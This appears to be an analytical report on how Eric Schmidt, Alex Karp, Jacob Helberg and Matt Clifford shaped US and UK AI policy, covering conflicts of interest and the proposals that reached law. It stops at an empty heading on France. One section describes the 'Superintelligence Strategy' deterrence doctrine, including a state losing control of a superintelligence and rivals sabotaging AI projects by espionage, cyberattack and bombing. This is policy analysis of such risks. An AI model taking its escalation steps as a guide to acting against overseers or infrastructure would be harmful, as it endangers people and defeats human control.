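In *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues that Schmidt and his "proxies" played a major role in shaping the legislation, which could benefit companies he had invested in. It cites White House meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other documents. Schmidt may well have helped keep up the pressure for funding. But the bill was already before both houses when his commission endorsed it, and a worldwide chip shortage then gave Congress a strong separate reason to act.

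The 2022 NDAA is a small but good example of the commission's wording reaching the law. In their March 2021 testimony, the commissioners asked the Pentagon to set "AI and digital readiness performance goals". Section 226 of the act, which Biden signed that December, directed the defence secretary to set performance objectives for artificial intelligence and "digital readiness". Congress is unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently.

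Several of the largest proposals failed. The Digital Service Academy at least reached the agenda, as Representative Stephen Lynch told the March 2021 hearing that he would co-sponsor a bill for it. But the government had no such academy when Schmidt reviewed the commission's record in 2023. He said it had done "OK, not great" on talent and that immigration reform was unfinished. Congress never came close to spending the proposed $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. The commission did best with changes that cost little and fitted easily into a defence act. Chip funding was the main exception, and it had many other supporters.

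### 19, 54 or 190

Counts of the commission's successes vary widely. The highest comes from the AI newsletter The Batch. Its *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), citing WIRED, reports that the commission's recommendations were written into "over 190 laws" in that year alone.

| Number | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Representative James Langevin, March 2021 | Provisions of the 2021 NDAA based on the commission's first batch of recommendations |
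| 19 | The commission, in WIRED and The Batch, 2021 | Recommendations included in the 2021 NDAA |
| 54 | Northrop, June 2022 | "Pieces of legislation" that the commission wrote and that became law |
| About two-thirds | Schmidt, at the FDD event, May 2023 | Share of the commission's draft legislation that is now in the NDAA |
| Over 190 | The Batch, 2021 | "Laws" containing the recommendations |

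The figure of 190 is almost certainly a mistake for 19. WIRED's article gives 19, and so does The Batch a few lines further down, citing the commission's former spokesperson, Tara Rigler. The figure also can't be 190 because the Congress that opened in January 2021 had enacted fewer than 100 bills of any kind by the end of that year. The 19 were recommendations that Congress included in a single act passed in December 2020, not separate laws.

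Most of the 54 "pieces of legislation" must also be clauses in larger acts. The number is plausible if the 2022 NDAA added a few dozen to the first 19, but we can't tell from it how many were already in other people's bills. Schmidt gave the two-thirds figure from memory and qualified it with "something like".

Two commissions can also claim the same success. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the AI commission's concerns. At the 2023 event, Gallagher listed the department's later bureau for cyber and digital diplomacy among the successes of his own cybersecurity commission. Both commissions may have helped, but adding up their achievements risks counting much the same thing twice.

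### What Schmidt stood to gain

Schmidt left Alphabet's board in 2019 and stopped advising the company in 2020, but he still owned about $5.3 billion of its stock in 2022, according to Northrop. He had also invested in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI software to the military, and sat on its board. In 2021 the company won a $1.5 million Air Force contract, a trivial sum compared with the value of his Alphabet shares. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* summarises another outlet's finding that his venture funds and others in which he had a stake had backed at least 57 AI companies.

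Some of the commission's recommendations would bring business to technology companies. The commission wanted the Pentagon to use "commercial AI solutions" for administrative work, and to build a shared AI platform using services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies". Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped to organise protests at Google against a Pentagon drone project, told WIRED that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted" and could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The proposals would benefit the whole industry at taxpayers' expense, without favouring Google over Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle.

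Other parts of the report fit Alphabet's interests less well. The commissioners warned that a few companies were coming to dominate AI, and that this threatened American competitiveness. The research infrastructure they proposed was supposed to help universities and start-ups catch up, but it would include cloud computing, which the government might well buy from the same large companies.

Framing AI as a race with China may have been worth more to Alphabet than any single contract. In a 2022 interview with Axios, which Northrop quotes, Schmidt called antitrust "a domestic issue" and said the real issue was to compete against China and win. An official who accepts this has a reason not to break up Google. But Schmidt made the argument after the commission had closed, and its report was less favorable to big companies.

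After hackers attacked Google in 2009, Schmidt argued that the company should stay in China. Northrop dates the change in his position on China to between 2018 and 2021, when he gave up his posts at Alphabet and backed a defence contractor. The timing suggests that his financial interests influenced him, but they are only one possible explanation. Attitudes to China were also hardening across Washington in those years, and Schmidt himself cited China's published plans to dominate AI and other technologies.

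The Tech Transparency Project found that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, when he was already chairman of the commission. In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the group presents the fund as one of his ties to that industry and accuses him of warning Americans about Chinese AI while pursuing business with it. The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but someone with money in Chinese AI stood to lose from the tougher controls on chip-making equipment that the commission proposed. The investment is therefore a reason to want full disclosure, but weak evidence that Schmidt shaped the commission's report to make money.

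### Closed meetings and abstentions

According to EPIC, which sued the commission, it worked largely in secret for its first year and opened none of its full or working-group meetings to the public. A judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records. In March 2021 Schmidt and three other commissioners nevertheless told Congress that they had "operated in a transparent manner" for the past two years.

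The lawsuit produced hundreds of pages of documents, including the commissioners' ethics forms. But WIRED reported that the details of their disclosures were blacked out, so outsiders still could not compare the members' investments with their recommendations. A spokesperson for Schmidt told WIRED that he had filed the required forms and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed them. A spokesperson for the private group that Schmidt founded after the commission closed told Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would withdraw from a discussion if they believed they had a conflict of interest.

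Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from the votes on chapters 2 and 11 when the commission approved the report, according to VentureBeat. Chapter 2 covered the foundations for the Pentagon's use of AI, and chapter 11 covered research spending and the national research infrastructure. Horvitz told Defense One that he had stayed out of recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Schmidt, or by Jassy or Catz, whose companies sold the same kinds of services as Google and Microsoft.

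Northrop found no evidence that the companies Schmidt had invested in received special treatment from the government. The court ruled against the commission's secrecy, and the ruling did not concern his investments. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told her that government cannot be completely separated from private interests, and that the checks should be careful but not so strict that they drive people like Schmidt away. That seems right but incomplete. If the disclosures had been published in full, Schmidt would have lost only some privacy, and others could have judged the conflicts for themselves.

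### A private successor

Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that would continue its work. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved with him. Robert Work joined the board, and Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt, became an adviser.

The idea came from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, according to AI Today (2025), a promotional magazine about SCSP. In the 1950s Kissinger had led Nelson Rockefeller's Special Studies Project, which called for an urgent military build-up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Historians credit the project with shaping American Cold War strategy.

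Kissinger and Schmidt also wrote books together. *The Age of AI*, written with Daniel Huttenlocher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in 2021, discussed how AI would affect human life. Northrop noted that a New York Times reviewer called it a "fairly forgettable entry in the genre". *Genesis*, written with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, followed in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. Neither book came with draft legislation, and their influence on law is much harder to trace than that of the commission's memos. Their main value to Schmidt may have been the partnership with Kissinger, who gave him a model for SCSP and a link to an older generation of strategists.

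SCSP tries to reach officials more directly. It runs a yearly AI+ Expo in Washington, where companies and officials meet. In the week of the 2025 expo, *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) described the AI industry as becoming part of the capital. SCSP has also produced an online course for middle managers in national security agencies, which it hoped about 25,000 federal workers would complete.

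By 2025 SCSP's staff were arguing for a national programme to build artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. PJ Maykish, its vice president for strategy, compared the programme with the Apollo moon landings and suggested that some of the work could be done on a military base, partly to avoid certain regulations. Schmidt had been more cautious in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he co-wrote in March 2025 that opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, so SCSP's proposals are not always a reliable guide to his views.

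Schmidt also had influence through the commission's former staff. At the 2023 event he said that people who work on a commission and then join the government become "your emissaries". He compared this to business, where a company is more likely to buy from you if you have placed one of your own people there. He had just met Seth Center, a former commission staff member, at the State Department. Schmidt's remarks are unusually open, but they show only what he hoped former staff would do.

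Schmidt's charitable initiative, Schmidt Futures, also indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in the White House science office, according to a Politico report discussed in *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Schmidt Futures denied any impropriety and said that 20 organizations had pooled money to help a "chronically underfunded" office. That may well be true, but the office advised the president on AI, and Schmidt was a major investor in AI.

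### What lasted

Some of the commission's changes did not last. The 2021 NDAA had the director of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary. In 2022 the department merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head also reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering, restoring a layer of management that the commission had tried to remove.

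The chip programme has also had mixed results. Factory subsidies went ahead, but in the same month the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre. The department called the original agreement unlawful. Congress had authorised the centre in the 2021 NDAA, and that law remained in force, but a new administration could still cancel the arrangement for carrying it out.

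## Alex Karp, Palantir and the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

Eric Schmidt's commission described AI as a competition with China that the United States had to prepare for. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, calls it an arms race. Palantir makes data analysis software, and its customers include the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Since 2023 Karp has argued that software companies have a duty to do military work for their country. In November 2024 another congressional commission, whose members included one of his advisers, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

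### Karp's Oppenheimer essay

The New York Times published Karp's essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* in July 2023, a few days after the film *Oppenheimer* opened. That spring, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking developers to stop work on more advanced AI for six months. Karp (2023) called such worries "not unjustified" but thought a halt would be a mistake, because America's adversaries would carry on regardless in what he described as "an arms race of a different kind" that had already begun.

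Karp bases his argument on deterrence. He says democracies cannot survive on moral appeal alone, and that their military power will increasingly depend on software. In his view, an adversary negotiates seriously only if it believes the other side could use force, so a country that hesitates to build AI weapons is weaker in negotiations as well as in war. But many of the engineers who could build these weapons refuse to. Google employees pressed the company to drop a Pentagon contract in 2018, and Microsoft employees objected to an Army contract a year later. Karp complained that such engineers would write software to place advertisements but not to help the Marines. He thought they owed a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible.

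Karp supported some regulation of AI. He wanted technical barriers and rules to limit the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. He acknowledged that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that its software helps armies select targets. But he added that the company's interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned", and his only example was that Palantir had never worked in Russia. The next day, Meyer (2023) noted in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* that Karp was the latest of many people to compare AI with nuclear weapons.

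### The Technological Republic

Karp turned the essay's argument into a book with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) argue that the American state once took on projects as large as the atomic bomb and the internet, then left innovation to the market, where companies focused on online shopping and social media. They want the software industry to rebuild its relationship with government and say Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in national defence.

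In an excerpt in The Free Press, Karp and Zamiska urged the United States and its allies to launch "a new Manhattan Project" without delay to develop AI weapons, such as swarms of drones that can find and kill an enemy cheaply. They expect these weapons to replace the atomic bomb as the main deterrent. They pointed out that the Pentagon had requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of its $886 billion budget. The figure is correct but leaves out about $1.4 billion in the same request for linking the armed forces' sensors and weapons, which also relies on AI.

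Silicon Valley was already becoming more open to military work when the book came out in February 2025. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses a year earlier, as Karp and Zamiska acknowledge, and two weeks before publication Google had withdrawn its promise not to build AI weapons. The book can't have caused these changes. Karp's earlier campaigning may have contributed, but so may the war in Ukraine and the prospect of Pentagon contracts.

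Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Schmidt called it "essential reading in the age of AI", a line the publisher prints on the paperback. The writer John Ganz recalls in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, that he called it "a terrible book". In *Book Notes*, scholarstage said they would have been "embarrassed" to publish it, but took its question about what engineers owe the nation seriously enough to write a separate essay on it.

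In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy*, William Hartung (2025), who studies the arms industry, quotes Karp's claim that the new Manhattan Project would let America and its allies "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI. Hartung replies that some Americans hoped for a permanent lead in nuclear weapons after 1945, and nine countries now have them. He also expects AI weapons to disappoint, as the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's missile shield did. That prediction looks too sweeping given the war in Ukraine, where drones have become central to the fighting. But both sides there have drones, which supports his point about exclusive control.

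### The 22-point manifesto of 2026

*Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Palantir condensed the book into 22 points in April 2026 and posted them on X, where they had 32 million views within days. The company repeated that the atomic age was ending and that AI would be the next deterrent. It also suggested that the United States reconsider its all-volunteer army, and that disarming Germany after the Second World War had gone too far. In the most controversial point, it described some cultures as "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that critics called the manifesto evidence of "techno-fascism".

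Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, reads both the book and the manifesto as a request for the government to spend heavily on Palantir's products, and dismisses the rest as "puffery". This reading explains the points about AI weapons well, and may also explain the ones about Germany and Japan, since Palantir sells to allied governments, which would buy more software if they rearmed. But a software company has no obvious commercial reason to want a military draft or better-paid teachers. Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, agrees that many federal employees deserve higher pay, but worries that this point might be an excuse for officials to run private companies on the side.

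Karpf also sees the manifesto as a show of loyalty to Donald Trump, who had praised Palantir two weeks earlier in a social media post that included its stock ticker. If so, it was risky, because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, the Democrats' chances in the midterm elections were improving and Congress was looking more closely at Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

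The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a permanent bipartisan body that reports annually to Congress. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Congress would fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the AI industry's supplies its highest priority, a "DX rating", which requires manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategies.

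The commissioners' findings do not indicate an emergency. They judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and thought China unlikely to catch up at scale by itself with current technology. They also reported more than $150 billion of state-led Chinese investment in chips since 2014 and a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can pursue that goal without running a programme to build AGI.

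In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the missing evidence and found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to race for it. The commissioners also made technical mistakes, such as referring to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, so Congress would not have known when its programme had succeeded.

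Lovely compares the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a little unfair to the commissioners, who did not claim that America was behind. They might also say that by the time anyone can prove China is racing for AGI, it may be too late to respond. That is a reasonable argument for protecting a lead and improving intelligence, but it doesn't show that China had started such a programme.

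The idea of a race became more persuasive in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that openly aims to build AGI, released a model close to the best American ones. The next day Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". He asked the government to spend more on data and computing power, and to have its agencies ready for AI by 2027.

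Karp, the commission and Wang described quite different races. Karp wanted better weapons, the commission wanted AGI, and Wang wanted wider use of AI and more spending on its inputs. An official could agree that the Pentagon needs more drones and still think a crash programme for AGI unwise. That position is harder to defend when all these goals are called one race with China, because objecting to any of them sounds like being willing to lose the whole race.

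### Jacob Helberg's two roles

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Karp. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," and the story mentioned his job at Palantir. Lovely asked him for comment and got no reply.

Helberg had a closer connection to the chapter on technology than most of his colleagues. He co-chaired the February 2024 hearing that the commissioners drew on, according to testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But this doesn't establish that he wrote the recommendation or that Karp suggested it. The commission has 12 members, chosen by congressional leaders of both parties, so Helberg needed other members' votes. No public draft shows who first proposed the wording.

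The commission's use of the phrase "Manhattan Project" is weak evidence of Karp's influence. Karp had opened his 2023 essay with the Manhattan Project, but others were also using the comparison. In July 2024, four months before the commission's report, the Washington Post reported that Trump's allies had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology.

Palantir would have gained only indirectly from the recommendation. It mostly builds software that puts other companies' models to use, so the first contracts would probably have gone to AI developers and data-centre owners. Helberg still had a conflict of interest, because more government spending on AI would help his employer. A commissioner without such a job could have made the same case with more credibility. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Helberg as an under secretary of state working on economic policy.

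### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt and Wang rejected the commission's proposal in March 2025 in "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper they wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built it first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would find both outcomes intolerable and would attack the project before it succeeded.

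They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying on the project and then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. To make the standoff safer, they wanted governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and allow some form of inspection.

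On this view, a Manhattan Project would invite the attack. The original project stayed largely hidden from the public in wartime, but satellites can see a giant data centre in the desert, and foreign spies can recruit some of its staff. China would know the programme's purpose because Congress would have announced it. The paper argued that the commission had assumed rivals would accept permanent inferiority, when they were more likely to sabotage the programme or speed up their own.

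The three authors still wanted America to compete. They proposed making more chips at home, securing the supply of drones, tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper appeared. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. It therefore has to decide when a rival has gone too far. That may be very hard to judge, because a data centre that serves a popular chatbot looks much the same from above as one training a superintelligence, and the most important advance might be a few pages of code. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts on suspicion could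 start a war by attacking a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

Sabotage may also achieve less than the authors hoped. Bombing one data centre delays a project, but the researchers keep their knowledge and may have copies of the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, later replied to critics that deterrence was still the best option. These problems weaken the case for deterrence more than the case against a Manhattan Project, because even if China could not reliably sabotage an American programme, it could still respond by starting its own.

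### Palantir's and Scale AI's contracts

Palantir depended on governments long before Karp's essay. In 2022 they provided about $1.1 billion of its $1.9 billion in revenue, according to its annual results. Sales to the US government alone were about $1.2 billion in 2024 and nearly $1.9 billion in 2025. Palantir had taken over work on Project Maven, the Pentagon contract that Google gave up, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million. That summer the Army signed an agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Because the agreement combined 75 existing contracts, much of that amount was not new business.

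If the Pentagon had spent 1 per cent of its 2024 budget on AI, instead of the 0.2 per cent that Karp and Zamiska complain of, it would have spent about $7 billion more. If Palantir had received a tenth of that, its revenue for the year would have been roughly a quarter higher. But the company's American commercial sales more than doubled in 2025, growing faster than its sales to the government, so Karp's military arguments do not explain all of its growth.

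Karp's position fits his company's interest almost perfectly, but he didn't change it in pursuit of profit. Palantir has worked for intelligence agencies since its early years, when the CIA's venture fund invested in it. Karp may well have built a defence company because he believed in defence work. Google, by contrast, gave up its restriction on weapons after military AI had become a large market.

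Wang's letter closely matched Scale AI's business, since Scale sold the data he wanted the government to buy. Scale also sold software to the military, and in the same week "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, the company announced a Pentagon contract to use AI in military planning. The paper is harder to explain by self-interest, because Wang argued in it against a national programme to build AGI, which would have needed enormous amounts of training data. Schmidt had more to gain from the passages on drones, because he had founded a company that made them for Ukraine. Hendrycks advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI for a token salary.

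Three months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its new superintelligence laboratory. Wang, who had co-authored a warning about national bids for superintelligence, now had an interest in a private company's effort to build it.

### What reached policy

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order said America was in a race for technological dominance and called for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single research platform. It did not set AGI as a goal or provide any money.

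The Genesis Mission probably owes little to the commission. In July 2024 the Department of Energy had already proposed a programme called FASST, which would use its laboratories' computers and data to build AI for science and security, and two senators had introduced a bill to authorise it. The Genesis Mission looks much more like that plan than a race to AGI. Palantir was among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part in the mission, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

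Congress wrote AGI into law a month later, in the 2026 NDAA. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials, who must forecast progress towards AGI, plan for its military use and propose safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Congress removed a definition of AGI that was in an earlier version.

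The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, a question that the commission had treated as settled. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027.

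| Proposal | Similar language in official documents | Programme by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karp: a Manhattan Project for AI weapons | The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" | Larger contracts for military AI, but no single project |
| The commission: a Manhattan Project for AGI | The Genesis order invokes the Manhattan Project, and the 2026 NDAA mentions AGI | A scientific research platform and a planning committee |
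| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence by sabotage | None in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 | No announced policy of sabotage |

The race with China had its clearest practical effect at the Pentagon. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department judged moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to adoption. Karp would presumably approve, but officials had talked about racing China for years before he wrote his essay, and no public evidence connects the strategy to him.

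The commission did not repeat its call for an AGI programme in its public 2025 proposals on chips and quantum computing, though one recommendation on advanced technology is classified. According to USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), it asked Congress to require tracking of advanced chips, as "Superintelligence Strategy" had proposed, and to let Chinese customers rent such chips but not buy them. It also set a new national goal for quantum computing for 2030. This time the commissioners said openly that they were presuming China was "actively racing" to build machines that could break codes.

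## Government AI reports written with technology founders in Britain and France

The British and French governments picked the technology founders and investors who would advise them on AI. In the United States, Congress set up the commissions on which Eric Schmidt and Jacob Helberg sat, and politicians from both parties chose most of the members. When British or French ministers follow an adviser's recommendations, the adviser may have persuaded them, or they may have picked someone who already agreed with them.

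### How Matt Clifford came to write the British plan

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people before they start a company. He has worked for governments of both main parties. Clifford says on his website that he led preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Within days of Labour's election win in July 2024, Keir Starmer's new government asked him for an AI plan.

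According to UKAuthority's *DSIT announces work on action plan for AI*, Clifford's task was to work out how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry and boost the technology's use. Ministers did not ask him whether the country should want more AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists Clifford as lead reviewer for only six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024, but work on the plan continued after that, and it was published on 13 January 2025. One footnote gives 3 December as the date a source was last checked, and another cites the department's internal estimates. When an MP asked whether officials had edited the text, the minister Feryal Clark replied in writing that the report was independent and that Clifford had "regularly updated ministers on progress" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is a normal way to write a government report,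 but it makes it hard to tell Clifford's ideas from the department's.

### Fifty recommendations and the answers

In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He wanted more computing power and public data for AI developers, wider use of AI in public services and business, and British "national champions" among the leading AI companies. He did not expect the market alone to fund a new challenger. He was surprisingly keen on state planning for a venture capitalist, and his models were Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's development board in the 1960s.

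The government responded to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) the same day. Ministers agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations and partly agreed with two. For the remaining one, on copyright, they pointed to a consultation they had already launched.

| Recommendations | What Clifford asked for | Answer, January 2025 | Progress reported by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6: computing | A plan backed by ten years of investment; 20 times more public AI computing by 2030; "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get faster planning approval and power | Agreed to all six, but promised a ten-year "roadmap" rather than ten years of money | Five zones chosen; a new supercomputer running in Bristol; £2 billion committed |
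| 7–13: data | At least five important public datasets for AI; British media that developers can license | Agreed to six, giving the same answer each time, that it would "explore" how; partly agreed on media | Over £100 million for a National Data Library; a pilot marketplace with 12 cultural institutions |
| 14–22: skills | More AI graduates, scholarships, headhunting and easier visas | Agreed to eight; partly agreed on visas | Master's scholarships, a headhunting team and wider visa routes |
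| 23–30: regulation | Support for the AI Safety Institute; looser copyright rules; regulators that report yearly on how they help AI | Agreed to seven; a consultation on copyright | £240 million for the institute, now the AI Security Institute; yearly reports still to begin |
| 31–46: public services | Quick pilots, faster purchasing and shared code | Agreed to all 16, in several cases only to study options | Tools for taking minutes and reading planning documents; faster tenders |
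| 47–49: business | AI "champions" for major industries; help for small firms | Agreed to all three | Eight champions; more funding for adoption |
| 50: British AI companies | A unit that can invest in companies and form joint ventures | Agreed, without listing direct investment among its powers | A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million |

The government's "agree" responses varied in how closely they followed Clifford's recommendations. He wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on AI innovation, but ministers agreed only to "request" reports from those with significant AI activities. He also wanted government AI specialists to be paid at least 75 per cent of private-sector rates. Ministers agreed to hire more specialists but did not mention pay. The department answered his recommendation to "procure smartly" by repeating it as a commitment.

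### What the government had delivered by 2026

A year later, DSIT's progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) said the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Some of these commitments, which the government had set itself, were weaker than Clifford's recommendations, so ministers could meet them without carrying out what he had recommended.

Much of this work, including the growth zones, was still at an early stage. The department credited the zones with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but companies can announce investments years before they open data centres, and the department listed getting the zones "from designation to delivery" among the tasks still ahead.

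Outside reviewers mostly accepted the official count and looked at what was missing. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) gave the government "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and found that it had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. MLex, a news service for lawyers and lobbyists, also found the least progress on regulation. The trade association techUK strongly welcomed the government's update, but its members sell technology to the government and benefit from much of the plan. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, was more critical on data. Its *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* found that AI tools often gave wrong answers about public services, partly because government bodies did not publish their data in a form the tools could use.

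The most important gap is legal. In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful models and to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among Britain's gaps. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) observed that the government's approach focused on the benefits for growth, though it credited ministers with reducing some risks to national security.

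### Clifford's investments

Clifford stood to gain from a plan that helped start-ups. He proposed that the government pay start-ups for each round they completed when bidding for its AI contracts, and that it invest in promising start-ups. Hundreds of other investors would also have gained, and the plan does not single out his companies.

The public could see only some of Matt Clifford's interests. DSIT first published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) on 10 October 2024, after his official period as reviewer had ended. *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund*, from the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that the declaration included shares in 43 companies, including the AI firm Faculty, but omitted the holdings of Entrepreneur First and his role advising a £40 million fund run by the consultancy Hakluyt. The department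 at first refused to release a full list. Democracy for Sale then obtained one under freedom of information law and reported in *Revealed* that Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies.

The department said Clifford had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior official. In another written answer, *Matt Clifford*, Clark (2025) stressed that Clifford's later job as the prime minister's AI adviser was unpaid and that officials had agreed safeguards with him. By late February 2025 Clifford had sold his shares in Faculty. As with Schmidt's commission, the declarations were private, so outsiders could not compare the advice with all of the adviser's investments.

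The sharpest criticism was about copyright. Clifford wanted Britain's rules on mining text and data to be at least as competitive as the EU's, which would make it easier for AI companies to train models on other people's work. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* reports the film director Beeban Kidron's complaint that a government hearing only from "those who stand to benefit from a policy" will be told it is a great idea. Clark said that Clifford had also consulted academics and civil society. But Clifford's footnotes lean towards industry sources. The claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a study of Google's impact in Britain, and the passage on visas cites a manifesto from a lobby group for start-ups.

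In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, planning to remain chairman of ARIA. Officials had known about the move since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, objected to a "clear conflict of interest". Two days later Clifford decided to resign. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Clifford's account that the decision was his own with The Guardian's report that senior MPs had forced him out. McDonald let him stay until 6 November, on condition that ARIA made no partnerships with Anthropic in the meantime.

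Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, argues that British start-ups now have to compete with the man who was supposed to champion them. The complaint is fair about access, because Clifford knows the officials who buy AI and had seen confidential information about British companies. It is much weaker as evidence about the plan, because he had finished it about 20 months before joining Anthropic. The plan also recommended partnerships with existing leading AI companies, so working for one of them does not contradict it.

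### The French commission

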